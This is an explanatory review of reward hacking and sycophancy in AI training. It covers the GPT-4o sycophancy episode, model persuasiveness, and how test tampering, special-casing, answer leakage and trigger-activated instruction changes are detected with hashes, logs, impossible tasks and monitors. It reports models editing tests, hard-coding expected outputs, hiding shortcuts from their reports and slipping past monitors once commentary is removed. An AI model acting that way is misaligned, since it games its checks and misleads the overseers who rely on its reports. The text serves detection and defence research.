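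Testing the finished model can miss such problems. Williams and colleagues ran their chatbots through two standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for instance, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Scores often did not change after training, even when every user in training was exploitable. When only 2% of therapy users were exploitable, the chatbot's scores were indistinguishable from those of the original model.

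Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made the tests even less informative. The examples improved test scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Standard tests contain few conversations like the ones in which the chatbot had learned to misbehave.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a real product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

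Before the release, OpenAI's internal tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small number of users who received the new version in a trial appeared to like it. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before it goes out, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly identified sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users had liked it.

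Within two days of the full release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. It changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI also monitored user feedback after the release, among other signals, so users may have helped expose the problem, but it doesn't describe what they reported.

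The expert testers had a different standard from users. They knew OpenAI's written guidelines for how its models should behave and could compare the replies with those, if only vaguely, whereas users judged whether they liked a reply. Distance from the model cannot explain why the testers noticed the problem, because they talked with it just as users did.

The episode is evidence that ratings from real users can favour a model that its developer considers harmful. It is poor evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also doesn't show that users were deceived, since people can recognise flattery and still press thumbs-up. Wong and colleagues' medical experiment tests the incentive to agree under controlled conditions.

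### How persuasive current models are

The models that Wen and Williams trained were small and are now old. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive much stronger models are, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The researchers instructed the models to persuade and did not train them on the participants' reactions, so the results show how much models can change people's beliefs, but not what reward training teaches models to do.

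In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. They moved participants 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the models moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching, with access to the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. A model raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

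The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Limiting how much a model can write to a rater might reduce its influence, although even the restricted models changed people's minds about as much as the best human persuaders.

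Participants said afterwards whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A developer who used these participants as raters and asked them to report deception would have learned almost nothing about where it had occurred.

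When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A rating given at the end of a conversation would measure the influence near its peak.

Unlike raters, these participants were forming opinions about policies, which have no answer key, and nobody had asked them to check the claims or paid them for accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues say persuasive models might influence the judgement of people who audit AI systems, among others, but they did not test auditors.

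## What changes to tests and reward code leave behind

Developers can check for tampering and other exploits of the tests with four kinds of artifact, which prove different things: file fingerprints, access logs, two scores for the same work, and passes on tasks that nobody can pass honestly.

### File fingerprints

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. Identical files always have the same hash, and in practice different files never do. Before an episode, the developer computes the hashes of the test and scoring files and stores these hashes where the model cannot write. If a file's hash is different after the episode, its contents have changed.

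The comparison does not show what changed the file or why. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) addresses the first question by hashing the files in a coding agent's workspace after every action, which ties each change to the action that made it.

### Access logs

An agent can also raise its score by reading something it should not, such as the answers to the test questions. Reading a file doesn't change it, so its hash stays the same. An access log records which files a program opens, and the developer can compare these with a list of files that were off limits. A match proves that the program opened the file, but not that the agent used its contents.

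In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) compared the output of an agent's commands with its submission to establish whether it had used what it saw. They reviewed 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks and confirmed a violation only when they had evidence of how the agent exploited the evaluation, that it did so intentionally, and that this affected its grade. A common violation was finding the reference solution in the code repository's version history.

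On one of these benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed violations by GPT-5.6 Sol on 68% of 104 tasks and by GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. They treat these rates as descriptive, not as properties of the models, because the setups differed in their access to version history and the internet.

### Two scores for the same work

Suppose the evaluation script in an agent's workspace reports 95% accuracy, but an untouched copy of the script gives 71% on the same work. The mismatch may come from tampering, but it isn't proof, because randomness or a small difference in the data can also change a score.

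The clean score can be wrong too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an older verifier that could not install its hidden tests if the agent had edited a supporting file that the tests also changed. Two models lost 44 runs to this fault, and none after the benchmark's developers repaired the verifier.

### Four levels of protection

*RewardHackingAgents* combines hashes, access logs and clean scores in one experiment. Each episode began with a fresh folder containing data, a training script and an evaluation script. An agent proposed edits to the files, and a program applied them, trained a small predictive model and evaluated it. The three tasks were to predict credit risk, classify images and judge whether sentences were positive or negative. The agents ran on two small open language models, TinyLlama and a larger Qwen model.

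The researchers looked for two kinds of cheating. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes the code that computes or reports the score. In leakage, the training script reads test data or answers that it should not see. Their evidence was the hash of the evaluation script, a log of the files opened during training, and any difference between the reported score and a clean one. They ran every agent under four sets of rules, which they call trust regimes:

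- *Mutable* lets the agent edit the evaluation script and lets training read the test files.
- *Evalhashlock* records changes to the evaluation script but computes the score with a clean copy stored outside the workspace.
- *Train_deny* blocks training from reading the test files but leaves the evaluation script open to edits.
- *Full_locked* computes the score with the clean copy and also blocks the test files.

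To measure the worst case, the researchers scripted an attacker that tried both kinds of cheating in every episode. They also ran agents that were asked only to improve the score.

| Regime | Scripted tampering that succeeded | Scripted leakage that succeeded | Ordinary agents' episodes with successful cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evalhashlock | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Train_deny | 100% | 0% | 50% |
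| Full_locked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each scripted figure covers 120 episodes per language model, and each figure for ordinary agents covers 240. The results were the same for both language models. Protecting the evaluation script did nothing to stop leakage, and blocking the test files did nothing to stop tampering. The ordinary agents never tried to read the test files during training, so protecting the evaluation script stopped all their observed cheating.

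The 50% figure needs some caution because the researchers counted any edit to the evaluation script as attempted tampering, whatever its purpose. They also combined two versions of the ordinary agent in equal numbers, so one version may have edited the script nearly every time and the other hardly ever. Still, the edits mattered, as reported scores were often well above the clean ones when the script could be edited.

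The detectors raised no false alarms on a control agent, but that agent never edited anything, so the result doesn't show whether they can recognise an honest edit. In the mutable regime, the reported and clean scores differed in 7 of the control agent's 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Neither the hashes nor the logs showed anything wrong, so the researchers labelled these mismatches inconclusive. A developer who treated every mismatch as tampering would have wrongly flagged these episodes.

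Protecting the evaluation script increased the ordinary agents' median episode running time by about 25–31%. The log misses some ways of opening a file, so the researchers suggest recording access at the operating-system level.

### Making tampering useless

Detecting a changed file and preventing the change from affecting the reward are separate tasks. Evalhashlock does both by recording the new hash and ignoring the edited script when it computes the score.

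If Wong and colleagues had used the original tests to compute rewards in their LeetCode experiment, a wrong answer that replaced the test function would have earned no more than an honest failure. Scoring with the original tests doesn't require a monitor that recognises tampering, so it avoids wrongly flagging honest answers.

A developer who only protects the score may never learn how often the model tries to change it, which matters because the model may later work somewhere with an unprotected test file. Recording hashes takes little work and reveals these attempts, but if the score isn't also protected, the developer must still decide what to do with the reward whenever a hash changes.

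A repair protects a task's answers only if it blocks every route to them. In case studies of three repairs, Luo and colleagues found that a repair could block the recorded exploit but leave the same answers reachable by another route. They therefore replayed the old exploit, had agents attempt the repaired task from scratch, and reviewed any new passes. None of the attempts they evaluated against the final repairs reached the protected answers.

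### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

A protected copy of the tests doesn't help against special-casing, because the special-cased code passes the original tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) exposed special-casing by making the tests contradict the specification, as Ozer and Nti later did in their smaller experiment.

Each task has two versions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result, such as a median of 3 instead of 2 for the lists [1, 3] and [2]. In the "conflicting" version, the tests contradict each other. For example, one requires 2 and another requires 3 for the same lists. Correct code fails both versions. The model's instructions are to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are wrong. A pass therefore shows that the model broke its instructions, whether by tampering or by special-casing.

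Zhong and colleagues built the tasks from 103 hard programming exercises from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real code repositories. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the contradictory tests. For the bug-fixing tasks, the researchers ran the new tests on the known correct fix and on the unchanged code, and discarded a task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

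GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug-fixing tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off exercises. On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, o3 passed 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, which accounted for at least 79% of their passes on the conflicting tasks. GPT-5 and o3 also used special-casing, objects that compared as equal to whatever the test expected, and code that returned a different answer on each call.

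The instructions and the tools made a large difference:

- With looser instructions that simply asked for a solution and banned edits to the tests, GPT-5 passed more than 85% of the conflicting exercises. The strict instructions cut this to 1%.
- When the model could flag a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting bug-fixing tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1.
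- Making the test files read-only worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly edited them, but it left special-casing possible.
- Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, although the models also solved fewer of the original, honest tasks.

Every pass on an impossible task counts as a cheat, so the benchmark also measures how many cheats a monitor misses. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors and gave them complete records of the agents' work. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on the exercises. On the bug-fixing tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. The monitors sometimes accepted a plausible engineering reason for code that contradicted the specification. The test results had already identified all of these cheats without anyone having to judge the agents' reasons.

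This evidence depends on the impossible tasks being well made. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which later used the benchmark, excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting bug-fixing tasks because of broken altered test files, some of which would not compile. If a model repairs such a file and then passes, the benchmark counts that as cheating, though the repair may have been sensible. Few attempts passed when the tests were hidden, and Zhong and colleagues noticed that most of those passes seemed to come from code written to handle unexpected tests. Such code is a weaker sign of cheating than an edited test.

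The method works only on tasks in which someone has planted a contradiction. A developer could mix some of these tasks into training to estimate how often a model cheats, but passing them must not earn reward, or training would reinforce the cheating.

### Scores for newer models

Ghosh ran the exercise part of the benchmark on three Claude 5.5 models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the passes were on one-off tasks, of which Sonnet passed 43%. These rates can't be compared directly with the 2025 rates, because Ghosh used different agent software and allowed three submissions instead of ten. Sonnet cheated far more often than Opus, the stronger model, whereas Zhong and colleagues had found that more capable models generally cheated more.

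Besides these 46 cheats, Ghosh recorded 9 in episodes where the instructions warned that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. Ghosh then tested two ways of catching all 55 without using the fact that the tasks were impossible. One was a set of fixed rules that checked for changed test files, forbidden reads, network use and test values copied into the solution, and the other was a language model that read the record of the episode. The rules caught 27 cheats and the language model caught all 55. Each flagged 5 of 202 honest passes.

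The rules did poorly because every cheat was a special case. None of the agents left an edited test behind, so comparing test files could not reveal the cheating. The language model also caught all 55 when it read only the agent's final report, but this depended on the agents admitting the special case, which they all did in the reports Ghosh had asked for. When nobody asked, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned the special case in 52 cheating episodes.

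### Safeguards in training

A developer can protect the grading files by keeping them out of the agent's environment until the agent has finished. Ghosh ran the agent in a container, an isolated environment for running programs. After the container had stopped, Ghosh copied each workspace and ran hidden tests on the copy in a new container, so the agent could not read the tests or alter the copy.

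*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes the same precaution in the training of Occamy-1.0, a model for office work. The Accio team fixed the grading rules before each attempt and hid them from the model. When an attempt ended, the system sealed the record of what the model had done, including the final state of its files, and the grader scored that sealed record. If part of the record was missing or inconsistent, the system set the attempt aside instead of training on it.

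During training, agents had recovered answers from grading files that became available too early and found reference answers in public datasets online. The system therefore adds the grading files only after it has sealed off the agent's process. To catch answers leaked online, the team also checks what agents retrieve from outside.

Occamy's developers also review traces, the full records of an agent's actions, in three stages. First, automatic detectors look for known exploits and odd patterns, such as a high reward for very little work. Each trace is then reviewed in the context of its task, and every suspicious case gets an independent second review. Finally, the team checks the most serious cases against the raw sequence of actions and the grader's evidence. It confirms a hack only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. In the latest audit, which covered 4,352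 traces, the team confirmed four hacks, all from repeated attempts at the same task.

Four episodes is a minimum count, because the audit leaves doubtful cases unconfirmed. The hacks were concentrated in one task, and the team takes this as a sign that they came mainly from faulty tasks rather than strategic deception by the model. Four episodes are thin evidence for that. In the team's other example of a faulty task, a required tool did not work, but some attempts passed anyway because the agent read the service's database directly. Developers often select training tasks that a model sometimes passes, so they could have chosen this one and reinforced the exploit. The team now applies its safeguards when selecting tasks as well as during training.

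Reviewing a trace is less certain than comparing hashes. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and nine language model judges looked for cheating when the models had internet access. By majority vote, the judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the models had looked up the source code. But the judges disagreed on 40–57% of those models' tasks.

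Training can also produce far more traces than people can read. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), training for Beam, an open model for coding and other agent work, generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks. At Occamy's rate of confirmed hacks, that would mean about 92,000 hacks, though nobody has shown that the rate applies to Beam. Reflection's safeguards include controlled network access for the isolated environments where agents work. The security company Gray Swan ran its reward hacking benchmark on Beam before release.

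### Changes that leave the outputs intact

Someone who judges only a system's outputs can miss a change to the system itself. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested this on deployed language model systems. They listed six components of each system, including the model, its standing instructions, its tools and the software that edits its output, and stored a hash of every component. They then altered one component at a time and compared two checks. One judged whether the outputs were acceptable, and the other tested whether the components' current hashes matched the stored ones.

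Across 7,560 examples, a set of fixed rules accepted 88.6% of outputs from the altered systems. GPT-5-nano, the strongest judge in the study, accepted 94.1%. The hash comparison rejected every altered system and accepted every unaltered one. The rules and GPT-5-nano accepted so many outputs partly because the alterations were meant to preserve the outputs under test, and many of the accepted outputs were correct. Asking GPT-5-nano to look for signs of alteration did not help, as it flagged 54.0% of outputs from unaltered systems and 52.6% of outputs from systems with altered instructions.

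Su and colleagues also proved a limit on any test that uses only outputs. Let ε be the average difference between the output distributions of the altered and unaltered systems on the test questions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For a test that uses N outputs,

|P(alarm | altered) − P(alarm | unaltered)| ≤ Nε.

If ε is 0.001 and the test uses 100 outputs, the two alarm rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If ε is 0, the rates are equal however many outputs the test uses, for much the same reason that Moya and colleagues' monitors could not distinguish training runs with identical records.

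An altered system can behave exactly like the original on test questions and still behave badly elsewhere. Su and colleagues changed one system's instructions so that the change took effect only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. The altered system made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary test question, but 81% of its outputs were harmful on questions with the trigger. The hash comparison caught the alteration because the text of the instructions had changed.

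The hash comparison covers only the components on the list. Su and colleagues left the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, off the list and then changed it. A third of the outputs changed, but every hash still matched. When they made a harmful change to another unlisted component, the system passed both checks on the ordinary questions but produced harmful outputs on 86% of the questions with the trigger.

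In these experiments, the researchers altered deployed systems, and no model tampered with its own training. The lesson about coverage still applies to reward code, because a score can depend on configuration files, software libraries and data as well as on the tests. A developer who hashes only the test files will miss changes to the rest. Hashing more files causes more false alarms, though, because harmless changes alter hashes too. When Su and colleagues reworded a system's instructions without changing their meaning, all its decisions stayed the same, but the system failed the hash comparison every time.

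## When tampering looks like ordinary work

A different hash shows that a test file has changed but not why, and programmers change tests for good reasons as well as bad ones. They may have dropped the feature a test checks, or noticed that its expected result was wrong from the start.

Numerical tests are a familiar example. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, and a test that requires exactly 0.3 rejects correct code. A programmer would relax the test to accept any result within, say, a billionth of the expected one. If a model relaxes a test of a median function to accept anything within 0.5, the test will pass code that returns 2 when the correct answer is 2.5. Both edits widen a tolerance, and telling which is reasonable requires knowing how accurate the result has to be.

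Replacing slow code raises the same problem. A programmer can speed up a function by storing its results in a lookup table. This is sound if the table covers every input the function may receive, but it is special-casing if the table covers only the inputs in the tests.

### One edit under two specifications

Suppose the tests for the median task require 2.5 for the lists [1, 2] and [3, 4]. An agent writes code that returns 2, changes the expected value in the test from 2.5 to 2, and reports that all tests pass.

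The combined numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the two middle values are 2 and 3. If the specification asks for their average, the right answer is 2.5, and the agent has altered a correct test to hide wrong code. If it asks for the lower of the two, the right answer is 2, and the agent has repaired a faulty test. Both conventions are common, and Python's standard library has a function for each.

| | Average of the middle values | Lower middle value |
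|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2.5 | 2 |
| Hash of the test file | Changed | Changed |
| Agent's code on the original test | Fails | Fails |
| Agent's code on the edited test | Passes | Passes |
| The edit is | A hack | A repair |

The artifacts are identical in the two columns. Scoring the work with the original tests gives the right verdict in the first case but denies reward to correct code in the second. A developer needs the specification and someone who can apply it to tell the cases apart, and sometimes even that isn't enough. If the specification says only "return the median", most readers would expect 2.5, but if an agent chose the lower value and openly reported its choice, the decision would be questionable but not a hack.

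Banning all edits to tests removes the need to judge whether an edit is a legitimate fix or tampering, and a hash comparison can enforce the ban. But an agent that finds a faulty test can no longer repair it. Unless the agent can report the fault, it must either submit correct code that fails the test or write code that reproduces the test's mistake. The ban therefore does more harm when more of the tests are wrong.

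### Broken tests

Even prominent benchmarks contain many faulty tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other developers in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), when it stopped using an older benchmark. Five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated from a detailed audit that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

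According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the faults arise because the tasks come from real software projects, which leaves some of them too strict, too vague or misleading. For instance, a test written for one particular fix may call a function by the name the original programmer chose. If the task description never mentions that name, correct code that uses another one fails.

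The Decoder also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Developers build training tasks from public repositories in much the same way as benchmarks, so training tasks probably have similar faults, although the share of faulty tasks could be higher or lower. When a task's tests reject correct code, an honest solution earns no more reward than a failed one. Models earn reward on such a task by guessing the unstated requirement, remembering the original fix or fitting their code to the tests, and training reinforces all three.

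Faulty tests also make a changed file weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks with editable tests, and 300 of the tasks have faulty tests. The agent correctly repairs the tests in 60 of those 300 tasks and weakens sound tests in 20 other tasks. A hash comparison flags all 80 edits, but three quarters of the flagged edits are repairs.

### Shortcuts that leave the tests intact

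Special-casing doesn't involve editing the tests, so there is no edit to judge. The test file's hash is unchanged, and a clean re-scoring gives the reported score. An integrity check can confirm that the right tests ran on the submitted code, but not that the code solves the problem.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of hacks, many of this kind, in *Terminal Wrench*. They started with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which an agent works at the command line, for example to configure a service or train a model. They added an instruction to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended, and ran more than 40,000 trials. After a further round of trials on the most promising candidates, they confirmed that 331 tasks were hackable. The collection contains 3,632 hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, as well as 2,352 honest successes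 from runs without the instruction to cheat.

The most common type of hack, found in 2,243 cases (62%), was a solution that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 849 cases the agent followed the specification literally but missed its intent, and in 339 it used a trivially simple method that happened to pass. The categories for replacing system tools, altering shared data and manipulating timers or scores have 986 entries in total. Because a hack can belong to several categories, these three cover at most 27% of the collection.

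Since Bercovich and colleagues asked models for hacks and kept only hackable tasks, the collection does not show how often models cheat without encouragement. It is useful for testing monitors because it contains both hacks and honest work on the same tasks.

### Monitoring without the agent's commentary

Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the record of each run and give it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. They prepared three versions of the record for every hack. The first was the original. In the second, they rewrote the agent's reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking but kept its actions. In the third, they kept only the agent's commands and their results.

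They measured the monitor's performance by its AUC, another name for the AUROC that Wen and colleagues used for their probe. Here it is the chance that a hack scores higher than an honest run. For example, suppose three hacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and two honest runs score 0.4 and 0.1. The hack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

| Version of the hacks | AUC | Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate | Average suspicion score |
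|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% | 0.96 |
| Reasoning rewritten | 0.95 | 62% | 0.91 |
| Commentary removed | 0.92 | 44% | 0.82 |

The detection rate nearly halved even though the AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. The AUC is based on every pairing of a hack with an honest run, whereas a monitor with a 5% false positive rate flags only runs that look more suspicious than 95% of honest ones. Without the commentary, 56% of the hacks fell short of that threshold. The AUC stayed high because, as the figures in the table imply, these missed hacks still scored higher than 85–89% of honest runs on average.

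Rewriting the reasoning hurt detection most for exploits that resembled legitimate work. The AUC fell by 0.04 for trivially simple methods and by 0.03 for solutions that followed the specification literally but not its intent, compared with 0.02 overall. This is probably because a crude method can pass for a modest attempt at the task unless the agent has written that it is aiming only at the tests, whereas replacing a system tool looks odd whatever the agent writes.

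Some models' hacks were also harder for the monitor to detect than others. With the commentary removed, its AUC was 0.95 for GPT-5.4's hacks, 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.6's and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The exact rates are uncertain for two reasons. First, the agents were following an instruction to hack and had little reason to hide it, so the original records may have been unusually easy to judge. The researchers edited the reasoning themselves, whereas an agent that deliberately conceals its changes may also act differently. Second, honest runs have the same average score, 0.18, in all three comparisons, which suggests that the monitor scored them only once, with their reasoning in place. A developer who hid the reasoning from the monitor would hide it for every run, and honest runs might then look more or less suspicious.

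### False alarms when hacks are rare

As with the LeetCode monitor, false alarms can outnumber real ones when hacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training episodes are hacks. At a 5% false positive rate, the monitor wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest episodes. If it reads the full record, it also flags 82 of the hacks, so about 14% of its alarms are real. Without the agent's commentary, it flags only 44 hacks, and about 8% of its alarms are real.

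In general, if a share p of episodes are hacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

When hacks are rare, the false positive rate applies to far more cases than the detection rate does, so reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining hacks. If a monitor caught all 100 hacks at the same false positive rate, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only from 14% to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% without catching any more hacks would raise that share to 45%.

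Hacks may also be rarer than 1%. If they were as rare as the confirmed hacks in Occamy-1.0's traces (about 0.09%), fewer than 2% of the alarms from the monitor with the full record would be real.

Even a monitor with many false alarms can save reviewers a lot of work. In the 1% example, a reviewer would find a hack in about one in seven flagged episodes, or one in twelve if the monitor had not seen the commentary, compared with one in a hundred episodes picked at random.

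An automatic penalty involves no such check, so it would lower the reward of 495 honest episodes along with that of 82 hacks. The harm would be greater if the false alarms had something in common. For example, if the monitor often mistook repairs to faulty tests for tampering, the penalty would teach the model to leave faulty tests alone.

### Attempted shortcuts and successful exploits

Calculating these rates requires first deciding what counts as a hack. An agent may delete a failing test and still fail because another test catches the same fault. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave such cases a separate label.

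Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had up to three rounds to solve each programming problem, with the test results available after each round. It could edit the test file on some problems but not others. The instructions told it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". When the tests were read-only, the instructions also said that code which recognised the example inputs and printed the expected outputs would count as success.

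GPT-5.4 then examined the final files, and each attempt at a problem received two labels:

- An attempted shortcut means that the files contain tampering with the tests, stored outputs, special cases or some other way around the evaluation.
- A successful exploit is an attempted shortcut that also passes the visible tests and fails at least one hidden test.

The researchers counted 2,478 attempted shortcuts in 15,200 attempts at new problems with editable tests. Only 333 of the shortcuts (13%) were successful exploits, compared with 4,304 of 5,466 (79%) on problems with read-only tests.

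When the tests were editable, monitors trained on successful shortcuts were poor at recognising attempted ones. Their AUC for attempted shortcuts ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. Most were below 0.5, meaning that those monitors usually ranked a shortcut as less suspicious than honest work. Because only successful shortcuts were labelled as positive examples, most attempts had counted as negative examples, alongside honest work. The same types of monitor scored between 0.95 and 0.998 when trained on attempts. The gap was smaller on problems with read-only tests, where most shortcuts succeeded.

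A developer who labels hacks only by comparing visible and hidden test scores could make this mistake without noticing. A failed shortcut earns no reward for passing, but the same behaviour may succeed on the next problem. Comparing scores also misses shortcuts when the code passes both the visible and hidden tests, and the model took such shortcuts in 150 attempts with read-only tests.

### Judging the edit or reading the code

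Jiang and colleagues also tested a monitor that flagged every attempt with a changed test file. Its AUC was 0.92 on problems with editable tests. About 98% of the shortcuts on those problems changed the tests, so the AUC implies that roughly one in seven of the other attempts did too. If none of the other attempts had changed the tests, the AUC would have been about 0.99.

A classifier that also considered the kind of edit, such as whether the model had removed test cases or altered expected results, reached 0.99. This suggests that many improper edits differ visibly from harmless ones. But the score may be inflated, because GPT-5.4 was given the same comparison of the test files when it labelled the attempts.

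Both methods scored exactly 0.50 on problems with read-only tests. No test file had changed, so neither had a basis for distinguishing 5,466 shortcuts from honest work.

When the researchers simply prompted Qwen3-8B to monitor the code, it scored 0.995 on problems with read-only tests, but only 0.67 where the tests were editable and most shortcuts involved changing them. If tampering were always easier to catch, we would expect the opposite. The special cases in the read-only problems were probably easy to recognise because the instructions had permitted them, so the model writing the code had no reason to disguise them. To judge a test edit, the monitor had to work out whether the new test was still fair.

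The researchers' best inexpensive monitor combined the model's internal activity while it wrote the code with simple features of the final files. It caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate. If 100 of 10,000 episodes contained a shortcut, the monitor would still raise 99 false alarms along with 99 real ones.

### A less permissive prompt

Jiang and colleagues then removed the permission to take shortcuts. With read-only tests, the share of attempts containing a shortcut fell from 22% to 0.9% (37 in 4,000), close to the 1% in the earlier calculation. One monitor that used only internal activity caught 73% of these shortcuts and flagged about 0.1% of honest attempts, which is roughly 27 real alarms and 4 false ones. This ratio is far better than in *Terminal Wrench*. But the 37 shortcuts came from only 10 problems, so the rates are rough.

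When the model could edit the tests, removing the phrase "by any means necessary" made little difference, and the model still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts. The same monitor, at the same threshold, caught 82% of these shortcuts but flagged 3% of honest attempts, about 30 times the rate when the model could not edit the tests. Almost all of these false alarms were attempts that had failed.

These monitors had an advantage over the one in *Terminal Wrench* because they learned from labelled examples of the same model doing the same kind of work. The programs were also short, and Jiang and colleagues note that the monitors' accuracy on deployed agents has not yet been measured.

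### The mix of tasks

A monitor's detection rate can also change because a model starts hacking different tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers used character training to teach versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of written principles, including never to game an evaluation. They then trained these models and the original on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. All of them, even the character-trained ones, learned to cheat on the impossible tasks from *ImpossibleBench*.

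Three Claude models served as monitors, with thresholds set for a 2% false positive rate. They caught most of the hacks on the programming exercises, with one exception: when Claude Haiku 4.5 could not see the reasoning, it caught 86% of the original model's hacks but 61% of those by the character-trained models. If 100 of 10,000 episodes contained hacks, about 30% of its alarms would be real for the original model and 24% for the character-trained models. The thresholds for the exercises came from only 187 honest episodes, so a 2% false positive rate corresponds to about four of them.

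On the bug-fixing tasks, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the other models' hacks, mostly because the two groups hacked different tasks. On the 70 tasks that every model hacked, the monitors caught both groups about equally often, so character training doesn't seem to have taught the models to disguise their cheating. A detection rate measured before training may therefore stop applying even if the monitor stays the same and each type of hack is as easy to detect as before.

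Hiding the reasoning had less effect here than in *Terminal Wrench*. It made no difference when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 was the monitor. Without the reasoning, Haiku 4.5 caught fewer hacks on the exercises but more on the bug-fixing tasks. The effect may have been smaller because the record of an impossible task contains both the specification and the test that contradicts it, so a capable monitor can find the conflict without the agent's comments.

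### Review of the code and a rerun of the work

Reading a submission and rerunning it can expose different hacks. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let agents cheat on research tasks and confirmed 505 hacks. A panel of three language models, which saw only the final code and the reported score, missed 33 of them (6.5%). A programmatic audit, which reran the work on unseen data and compared the hashes of protected files, missed 38 (7.5%). Each check caught some hacks that the other missed.

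The panel's miss rate may be too low, because Huang and colleagues also used language models to confirm the hacks, so the 505 would not include any hack that fooled both panels. The review panel flagged none of 102 honest submissions, but with a sample that small, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, the 9,900 honest episodes in the earlier example would produce about 356 false alarms.

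## Models that hide the changes they have made

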